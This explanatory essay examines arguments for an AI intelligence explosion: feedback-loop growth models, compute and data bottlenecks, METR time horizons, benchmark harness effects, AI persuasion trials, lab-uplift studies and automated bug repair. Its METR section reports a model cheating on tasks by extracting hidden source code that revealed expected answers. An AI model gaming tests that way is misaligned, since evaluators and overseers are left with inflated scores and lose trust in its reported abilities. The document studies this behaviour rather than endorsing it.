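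Some loops take only seconds, such as an agent redesigning its scaffold, but the scaffold is a small part of what makes the agent capable, and such gains would probably soon run out. Better methods for the main stage of training take months, and a new generation of chip-making equipment can take decades. The paper therefore predicts that growth would instead speed up while machines were replacing people in the loop and shortening it, settle at a fast but steady percentage rate once the loop could get no shorter, and level off when the system neared a limit of its hardware, training data or basic design.

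Such a limit might lie far above human ability, so acceleration could matter a great deal even if it didn't last long. Even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would fit a decade of progress into a year. It is also hard to predict how long acceleration would last. The worked example holds *E* at 1.2 forever, but in practice *E* may rise or fall as the field advances. A measured value above 1 is therefore evidence of acceleration now, but only weak evidence about what happens several doublings later.

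### What the available figures imply

Cunningham and colleagues made a first attempt to check the condition against data. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute (the computing power used to test ideas) into a single quantity, research effort. They then need two numbers for their calculation.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to have grown about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Comparing models, they find that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold (e, the base of natural logarithms). They assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index as much as an equal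 increase in compute.

One point on the index therefore corresponds to a rise in efficiency of about 1/6.5, or 15 per cent. With a return of 1, research effort must also grow by 15 per cent for the next gain of that size to arrive as quickly as the last. So progress accelerates on its own only if an AI system that scores one point higher increases research effort by more than 15 per cent.

They estimate how much a point really adds by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, whereas 15 per cent a point would have produced a gain of more than ninefold. On these figures, the loop is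 too weak to sustain acceleration.

None of the inputs is solid.

| Input | Value used | Weakness | Effect of a different value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Threefold a year | It covers only the main stage of training; Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated tenfold for the whole process in 2026 | Tenfold would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent |
| Growth of research effort | Threefold a year | Nobody outside the laboratories knows how they divide their spending, and OpenAI's coding agents took a hundred times larger share of its research compute after six months | Faster growth would raise the threshold |
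| Effect of efficiency on the index | 6.5 points | It treats better algorithms and more computing power as interchangeable | A smaller effect would raise the threshold |
| Gain in productivity | Fourfold | Staff estimated it themselves, and the survey accompanied another model, Claude Mythos Preview | A smaller gain would lower the 9 per cent |

Ho's estimate alone would reverse the conclusion, since 9 per cent is above 7. Other corrections have the opposite effect. A person who works four times as fast doesn't quadruple research effort, because research also needs computing power. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) estimated that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model. If staff account for a similar share of research effort, a fourfold gain in their productivity may add only about 3 per cent a point.

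The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. Two of them, in a note for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is most useful for showing which numbers the laboratories would have to publish before anyone could do it properly.

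### Bottlenecks

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, is a formula for Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/(1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose a research team spends 60 per cent of its time writing code, 30 per cent waiting for experiments and 10 per cent deciding what to try. An AI that writes code ten times as fast makes the team 2.2 times as fast, and one that writes it instantly makes the team only 2.5 times as fast.

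The law assumes that the team keeps needing the same mix of work. But if code costs nothing, the team might write better simulations and run fewer experiments. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution. When it is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When it is above 1, more of one input can make up for any shortage of the other, but between 0 and 1 it can do so only up to a point.

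In Tadepalli's model of AI research, the speedup from automation depends heavily on how well tasks can substitute for each other. The model can be applied to a case where AI does nine-tenths of the tasks with unlimited computing power and a fixed number of people do the rest. If the tasks can't substitute for each other at all, research goes at most ten times as fast, as in Amdahl's law. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, Tadepalli's main assumption, the limit is about 370 times. He took the 0.61 from a model of automation in the whole economy, so it may not describe an AI laboratory.

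*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives two estimates of how easily researchers can substitute for experimental compute, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One is based on how much the companies increased computing power per employee as it became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. At that value, extra AI researchers could make up for a lack of computing power by choosing and designing experiments more carefully.

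But results from small networks can be misleading, so researchers may need to experiment at close to full size. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis, counting how many of the largest training runs a company's research compute could support. Computing power had become cheaper, but the largest models had grown so much that each run cost more relative to wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments, and self-sustaining acceleration would require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

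The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the version with large experiments, this implies that the number of experiments never changed. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs used about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments used the other 90. A better test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power, which Cunningham and colleagues propose but expect to be expensive.

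Data could be another bottleneck. The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of text from the web. A laboratory can filter out low-quality text only once, but it can keep paying for new practice problems, and AI may learn to write those. Ho and colleagues (2024) concluded instead that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, in which case data is unlikely to run short.

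Gains in algorithmic efficiency can themselves depend on computing power. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older kinds of networks with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest models. According to Tadepalli, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, with a factor of about 2,700 coming from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training and a factor of about 2.6 from everything else. Most of this progress would therefore have done little for a laboratory whose computing power stayed at its 2012 level.

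Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute of 100 units, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further adds nothing unless training compute also increases. They also offer a less discouraging explanation of the findings. Laboratories may have discovered algorithms that suit large training runs because they kept scaling up their own. AI researchers with a fixed stock of computers would have a reason to look for algorithms that suit it, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

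### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

Acceleration can start even when there are bottlenecks. Suppose a training run takes 100 days, and AI is good at optimising the calculations that take up half that time. Doubling the efficiency of those calculations saves 25 days, doubling it again saves 12.5, and doubling it a third time saves about six. The early gains are large, but the run can never take less than 50 days unless AI also learns to speed up the other half. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think spurts are very likely.

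A spurt can also end because a component is already close to its limit. For example, if the low-level code that carries out a network's arithmetic uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may do so again. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify and least with new network designs. The number of optimisations found by AI could therefore rise steeply just before the easy ones run out.

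Acceleration might also be confined to some abilities, which is Chalmers's correlation obstacle again. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. If only narrow capabilities accelerated, AI might improve rapidly at programming and mathematics but no faster than before at running a school or writing a constitution. Broad capabilities would accelerate too only if each gain in algorithmic efficiency continued to raise them. Those gains could stop helping if, for example, running a school takes experience that no better algorithm can supply.

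The separation may not last. A narrow system might discover how to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost everything. But step 6 of the argument, in which the machine goes on to do every task, requires such a discovery, and *E* > 1 doesn't guarantee one. It also follows that progress on the Epoch index and similar benchmarks could accelerate while most people noticed little difference.

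### When AI does only part of the research

Eth and Davidson ask what happens after full automation, and the 9 per cent figure refers to AI's help in the recent past. Tadepalli models the period between, in which AI takes over a growing share of research tasks. Throughout this period, AI must keep learning to do tasks that only people could do before, and it must keep getting more work done with the same computing power.

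Neither greater efficiency nor learning new tasks is enough alone. If AI becomes ever more efficient at a fixed set of tasks, the people doing the rest limit growth. If it instead learns new tasks but gets no more efficient, a fixed stock of computers has to spread the same amount of artificial labour over more and more tasks. As with the fixed staff in Jones's equation, growth then slows as ideas get harder to find.

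Tadepalli estimates a return like *λ*/*β* above for each kind of progress, and both returns must be greater than 1. The efficiency return is easier to estimate. The computing power needed to run AI at a given level of performance seems to have fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07.

Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so for the other return he uses METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research that still needs people. This gives a return of 3.45.

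Both estimated returns are above 1, but one only just is, and the uncertainties are wide. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published ranges, and both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The return for efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. How fast AI is getting cheaper to run accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

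The automation estimate is the more doubtful of the two, despite its larger margin. It assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and that METR's test tasks have the same distribution of lengths as the work of an AI laboratory. But a short decision, such as which experiment to abandon, may be harder to automate than a week of programming. Tadepalli also leaves out experimental compute, so his result applies only if Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic estimate is wrong.

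Tadepalli's figure of 49 per cent is compatible with the finding that the loop is still too weak. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress sustains its own acceleration now, while Tadepalli asks whether it eventually would if recent trends continued. The loop could be weak today and still pass the threshold once AI does most of the research.

### Loops through the economy and between laboratories

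All these calculations hold the stock of computers fixed, although capable AI earns money that buys more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, give a general rule for several loops that feed each other. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up the improvement of software by 0.8 per cent and the growth of computing power by 0.3 per cent, and that 1 per cent more computing power speeds up its own growth by 0.8 per cent and the improvement of software by 0.3. Neither loop can sustain acceleration alone. But if both grow by 1 per cent, each then grows 1.1 per cent faster, and the pair accelerates. (In the general case, the dominant eigenvalue of the table of elasticities must be greater than 1.)

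This makes acceleration easier to reach but probably slower, because data centres and power stations take years to build. Funding also depends only loosely on capability at present. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but most of what they spend comes from investors, who could lose confidence at any time.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) revives Turing's comparison with an atomic pile. It defines a reproduction number that compares how much a gain in AI's research ability helps later research with how much harder further progress has become. If the number is above 1, the effect of a small gain grows from one generation of AI to the next, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. In the paper's basic model, hiring more people or buying more computers speeds up progress without changing the number. A laboratory could therefore advance very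 quickly while below the threshold, or pass it without anyone noticing, because amplification just above 1 is slow. The length of the development cycle also limits amplification. If the number is 1.2 and a new generation takes six months, the effect of a gain can grow by at most 20 per cent every six months, however large the research budget.

Suppose each of two laboratories has a number of 0.8 on its own and gains another 0.3 from the other's published papers, departing staff and software. Together they reach 1.1. This expresses Hanson's picture mathematically: the field improves itself although no single machine or company could. In one of Burtsev's simulations, three laboratories that share freely, each below the threshold, get from human-level to far superhuman AI in 2.8 years. Three secretive laboratories take 6.1 years, even though the leader starts exactly at the threshold and all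 three put in more effort. Burtsev chose the coefficients to show how the mechanism works, not to forecast dates. Nobody has yet measured how much one laboratory's improvements speed up another's research.

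## Where learned programs beat people, and where they do not

The growth models assume that machines can take over one research task after another. That assumption rests on the first step of the argument, that a learning machine can match or beat people at any task where a verifier can score the results. Direct comparisons between machines and people can test that claim.

### What AlphaZero learned

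After AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go, DeepMind built AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by the same method. AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. At first, both are little better than guesses. A search procedure then explores several hundred continuations, concentrating on the moves the network rates highly, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results of the games. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

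The network's knowledge greatly reduces the need for search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, which examined 70 million. AlphaZero was compared with people only indirectly, through conventional programs, which could already beat human champions at chess and had recently begun to do so at shogi.

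People supplied the rules of each game, including what counts as a win, which gave AlphaZero a perfect verifier. They also supplied the learning algorithm, the search procedure and the layout of the network. Training greatly improved AlphaZero's play without changing any of these. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program could be both general and strong, but only the method was general. Each game needed its own training, and the weights learned for chess were useless for Go.

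### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

By late 2026, a single language model could reach the top of very different tests. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Each has a definite answer that a computer can check and that is very hard to guess. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, scored 98 per cent. The natural human comparison is with each problem's author, because a specialist in one branch of mathematics may not know how to start on a problem from another. The format leaves out much of what mathematicians do, such as deciding which questions are worth asking.

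ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a player can make sense of something new. It is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve every game. The test comes from ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* takes its human baseline from about 500 members of the public, chosen without regard to their skill at puzzles. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

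ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference came from the harness, ARC Prize's word for a scaffold. In the Standard harness, which produced the lower score, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

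The harness mattered more than how long the model reasoned. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, well above its best score in the Standard harness. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same mistake. The like-for-like comparison, with both models in the Standard harness, is 62.7 per cent against 7.8. OpenAI had already raised Sol's score sharply by retaining its reasoning and condensing its conversations, as described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Strands Agents, a vendor describing its own product, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per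 cent in the Strands harness, against an official 30.16.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same interface. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, who remember their own reasoning between moves. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

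ARC Prize also tried a harness that let Astra write and run code. Astra built separate tools for each game, including a maze solver that it later extended with modules for combat and moving patrols. The human players had no such tools, so the contest was not fair, but Astra's tool-building is an example of a model extending its own scaffold to do a new task. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the world lacks.

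### How METR measures the length of a task

A score of 98 per cent in mathematics can't be compared directly with one of 62.7 per cent in unfamiliar games. METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, puts different tasks on one scale by measuring how long each takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

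An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, the curve uses the logarithm of a task's length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to sixteen. In symbols,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *k* is the steepness of the curve. For OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, *h* was 2 hours 17 minutes. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives its 80 per cent horizon as only 25 minutes. Together these figures imply that *k* is about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 66 per cent chance on a one-hour task and roughly a one in four chance on an eight-hour task. Extended to 99 per cent reliability, it gives a horizon of about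 half a minute, although METR does not report that figure because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

The two horizons are so far apart because length is only a rough guide to difficulty. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 could do every task below a certain length and none above it, as in Tadepalli's model, the two horizons would coincide. Reliability matters more when tasks depend on each other. An agent with a 50 per cent chance at each of five successive tasks completes all five about 3 per cent of the time, while one with an 80 per cent chance does so about 33 per cent.

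Horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, METR warned that its suite gave unreliable results above 16 hours. The suite has so few tasks that long that a couple of them can decide the result. Suppose it had ten tasks of about 16 hours and the curve kept GPT-5's steepness. An agent that solved five of them would have a horizon of 16 hours, while solving seven would raise it to about 45 hours.

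Cheating can have the same effect. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to get a better score. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts.

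| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure underestimates Sol if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits Sol for the wrong skill, and discarding the attempts leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its competitors.

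### Persuasion

No program can check whether an argument has changed someone's mind, but researchers can ask people for their opinion before and after they hear it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table gives the shift in opinion, in points, relative to the control group.

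| Human persuaders | Pay or preparation | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight paid hours of research, choice of topics | 8.3 | 4.6 |
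| 43 of those debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

The AI won mainly by writing faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasiveness. The AI clearly won in text chat, but the experiments don't show that it argues better, word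 for word, than a good debater. Canvassers might also do better in person or with people they know.

Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The charity appeal had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

The result is also a reason to distrust people's approval as a verifier. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were hardly any more likely to suspect dishonesty when more of the claims were false. A learner rewarded for convincing its judges could therefore get a high score by making many claims, true or not.

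### Work at a laboratory bench

Language models do better than experts on some written tests of biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the models also help beginners do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of the time. The participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks such as keeping cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

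Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the other group, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures even when they didn't finish. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. It may be easier to learn how to handle cells by watching someone do it.

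The trial is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With the rates they got, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, they estimate that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better advice. The trial also compared people with and without AI, so it did not test how well a machine would do if it controlled the equipment.

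### Work that is hard to score

Much office work is hard to score too, even though it isn't physical. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, whereas an employee relies on earlier conversations and knowledge of the firm. METR therefore compares a two-hour task with two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than by an automatic test.

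METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. For instance, they were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations the models designed useful.

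In the same month, SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reported low scores on GDPx, a benchmark of long, realistic tasks in eleven fields. In finance, for example, an agent may have to search thousands of files for what it needs. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 per cent of the tasks and Astra 9.6 per cent. Every model scored zero in law.

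These scores partly reflect how the models were tested. SemiAnalysis thinks that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra. The tasks came from start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and so have a commercial interest in showing what the models still cannot do. Without scores for human professionals on the same tasks, we can't tell from the 12 per cent score how far the models are behind people. Still, it is striking that a model could score 99.9 per cent on unfamiliar games and less than 10 per cent on these tasks.

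A lack of practice partly explains the pattern. A test suite can mark thousands of attempts at a programming exercise in a day, but nobody can mark thousands of legal strategies that quickly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks give a misleading picture of progress because their makers choose tasks with a clear right answer. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google that show much shorter time horizons on real work than forecasts based on METR's chart.

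### Why no list of benchmarks can establish "any task"

Even if a machine beat people on every existing benchmark, the selection that Naam describes would remain. People build benchmarks for tasks they know how to score, so the results would be little evidence of how the machine performs on other tasks.

Researchers could reduce this bias by drawing tasks at random from a catalogue of everything people do at work and having experts judge the results. If a machine matched people on all 60 tasks in such a sample, researchers could be 95 per cent confident that it would fall short on fewer than one in twenty of the rest. In a catalogue of 20,000 tasks, it could still fall short on nearly a thousand. The catalogue would also leave out unpaid work and jobs that do not exist yet. A sample could therefore support the claim that a machine matches people at most tasks, but not that it matches them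 at every task.

A list of failures can't refute the claim either, because the claim is about what machines can learn, and machines that scored zero in law in November 2026 might score highly a year later. Replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness raised the score from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. To show that some task is beyond machine learning, a sceptic would have to explain why practice could never help.

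The first four steps of the argument require much less than a machine that outperforms people at every task. A machine could be hopeless at law and laboratory work and still be good enough at finding and fixing faults in code to improve its own learning program.

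## Experiments on automated debugging

To debug a program, a programmer reproduces the failure, locates the fault behind it, proposes a change, runs the tests, and checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. This last check is needed because a patch can pass every test and still be wrong.

### A small bug and a bad patch

Suppose a program reports the median salary in each department of a firm. One department has two people, who earn £20,000 and £40,000. The program reports £40,000, but the median is £30,000.

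A programmer reproduces the failure by giving the program just those two salaries and getting £40,000 again. She then locates the fault by checking what the program computed at each stage. It read and sorted both salaries correctly, so the fault must be in the next line, which picks the middle salary. When the number of salaries is even, there are two in the middle, and this line takes the higher one.

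She proposes that the program return the average of the lowest and highest salaries when the number of salaries is even. She then runs the tests, which cover departments of one, two and three people, and the patched program passes them all.

The patch is wrong, but she will find out only if she tries a case that the tests leave out. For salaries of £20,000, £25,000, £35,000 and £100,000, the median is £30,000. The old program reported £35,000, and the patched one reports £60,000 because it averages the lowest and highest salaries. It should average the middle two, which are also the lowest and highest in a department of two.

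### Programs that search for patches

In *Algorithmic Program Debugging* (1982), Ehud Shapiro automated the second step. His debugger reran a faulty program and asked the programmer whether its intermediate results were right. For the salary program, it would ask whether the sorted list was correct (yes) and whether £40,000 was its median (no), which shows that the fault is in the step that finds the median. The debugger could find one bad step among a thousand with about ten questions by asking each time about a result near the middle of the remaining computation. The programmer still had to know the answers and write the fix.

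GenProg, which Westley Weimer and colleagues introduced in 2009, uses a test suite instead of a programmer to judge possible repairs. According to *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018), it randomly deletes, adds and replaces pieces of a program. It takes the code it inserts from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that the necessary code probably exists there already. It keeps the variants that do best on the tests and continues to change them until one passes every test. In 2012 its developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large programs.

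Three years later, Zichao Qi and colleagues examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. Many of the patches had been accepted without producing the right output on the test cases, because the testing scripts used weak proxies for success, such as whether the program finished without reporting an error. The researchers corrected the scripts and counted again. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) gives the results for the same 105 cases.

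| System | Correct patches | Patches that passed the tests but were wrong | Share of passing patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 2 | 16 | 11% |
| RSRepair | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| AE | 3 | 24 | 11% |

Most of the passing patches, including all the correct ones, were equivalent to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues therefore built Kali, a system that can only delete functionality. *Astor* (2018) describes a Java version of Kali that removes lines, inserts early exits so that later lines never run, and makes conditions always true or always false. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) reports that Kali found at least as many correct patches as the three more elaborate systems.

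If the only test of a broken feature checks that the program doesn't crash, a patch that deletes the feature will pass. According to *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020), such patches often introduce security flaws as well as removing functionality. The deleted code might have checked a password, for example.

An experiment on 224 bugs in Java programs had a similar result. *ARJA* (2017) reports that GenProg, Kali and a third system together found test-passing patches for 47 of the bugs, and that a manual check confirmed correct repairs for nine. These figures are a little uncertain because a single analyst judged each patch, as *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) acknowledges. The systems also stopped at the first patch that passed, so they may have missed later, correct ones.

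### Why weak tests favour wrong patches

Usually, many wrong programs pass the same tests as the right one. Suppose one correct patch and nine wrong ones would pass the tests, and a search comes across them in random order. The first patch it finds will be wrong nine times out of ten. A faster computer will find a patch sooner, but the patch will be just as likely to be wrong. Adding a test that rules out eight of the nine wrong patches raises the chance of finding the correct one first from 10 per cent to 50.

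In 2015, Edward Smith and colleagues tested automatically generated patches by giving each program two test suites, one for building the patches and a held-out one for judging them. According to *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?*, the patches often broke functions that the first suite had barely tested, and suites that covered more of the program led to better patches.

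A machine can also write extra tests. Qi Xin and Steven Reiss built a tool called DiffTGen, which compares a program before and after a patch and generates tests aimed at the differences. It caught 49.4 per cent of the wrong patches that various repair systems had produced.

### How language models debug

A language model is trained on a great deal of code written by people, so the changes it proposes resemble changes that people would make. Correct patches are therefore much more common among the first few patches it proposes than among random edits, and a wrong patch is less likely to pass the same test suite before a correct one is found.

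An agent built on such a model can carry out all five steps. It reads a bug report, searches the code for the names in the report, and writes a short script that reproduces the failure. It then edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Companies train models on such tasks by rewarding patches that pass the tests, and some researchers use agents to invent bugs for this training.

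The best-known test of this ability is SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released in October 2023. It contains 2,294 problems from twelve public Python projects. The model gets the code from before the problem was fixed, along with the users' description of the problem, and has to write a patch. Hidden tests then check that the patch fixes the problem without breaking features that worked before.

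Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved 1.96 per cent of the GitHub issues in SWE-bench. It was given a selection of files and had to write each patch in one attempt, without running any code. The following year, Yang and colleagues gave a version of GPT-4 a scaffold with commands for searching, editing and running code. It solved 12.5 per cent of the issues, compared with 1.3 per cent without the scaffold. The model's weights hadn't changed, so the gain came from the scaffold, which let the model reproduce failures and see the results of its edits.

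### What was wrong with SWE-bench

Some of the original problems were too vague to solve, so in August 2024 OpenAI had programmers select 500 sound ones, known as SWE-bench Verified. By late 2025, the best models solved about 80 per cent of these. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require a function name that the problem description never mentions.

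The 59.4 per cent comes to 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. If the faulty tests rejected every reasonable solution, a model couldn't score more than about 84 per cent by skill alone. It could score higher by memorising the original repairs, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A rise from 80 to 90 per cent might therefore come from memorisation rather than greater skill. The audit also covered only problems that models tended to fail, so it would have missed tests that accept wrong patches, as happened with GenProg.

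OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example of memory helping on a related benchmark, where models attack known security flaws in Google's Chrome browser. Astra received a description of one flaw but couldn't exploit it. It then recalled another, made public later, and used that to take control of the program. Astra scored 100 per cent on this benchmark, but its success rate was 31.5 per cent on a version limited to flaws disclosed after its training data ended. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the first combines the best results of five attempts and gives credit for partial progress, but memory probably explains some of the difference.

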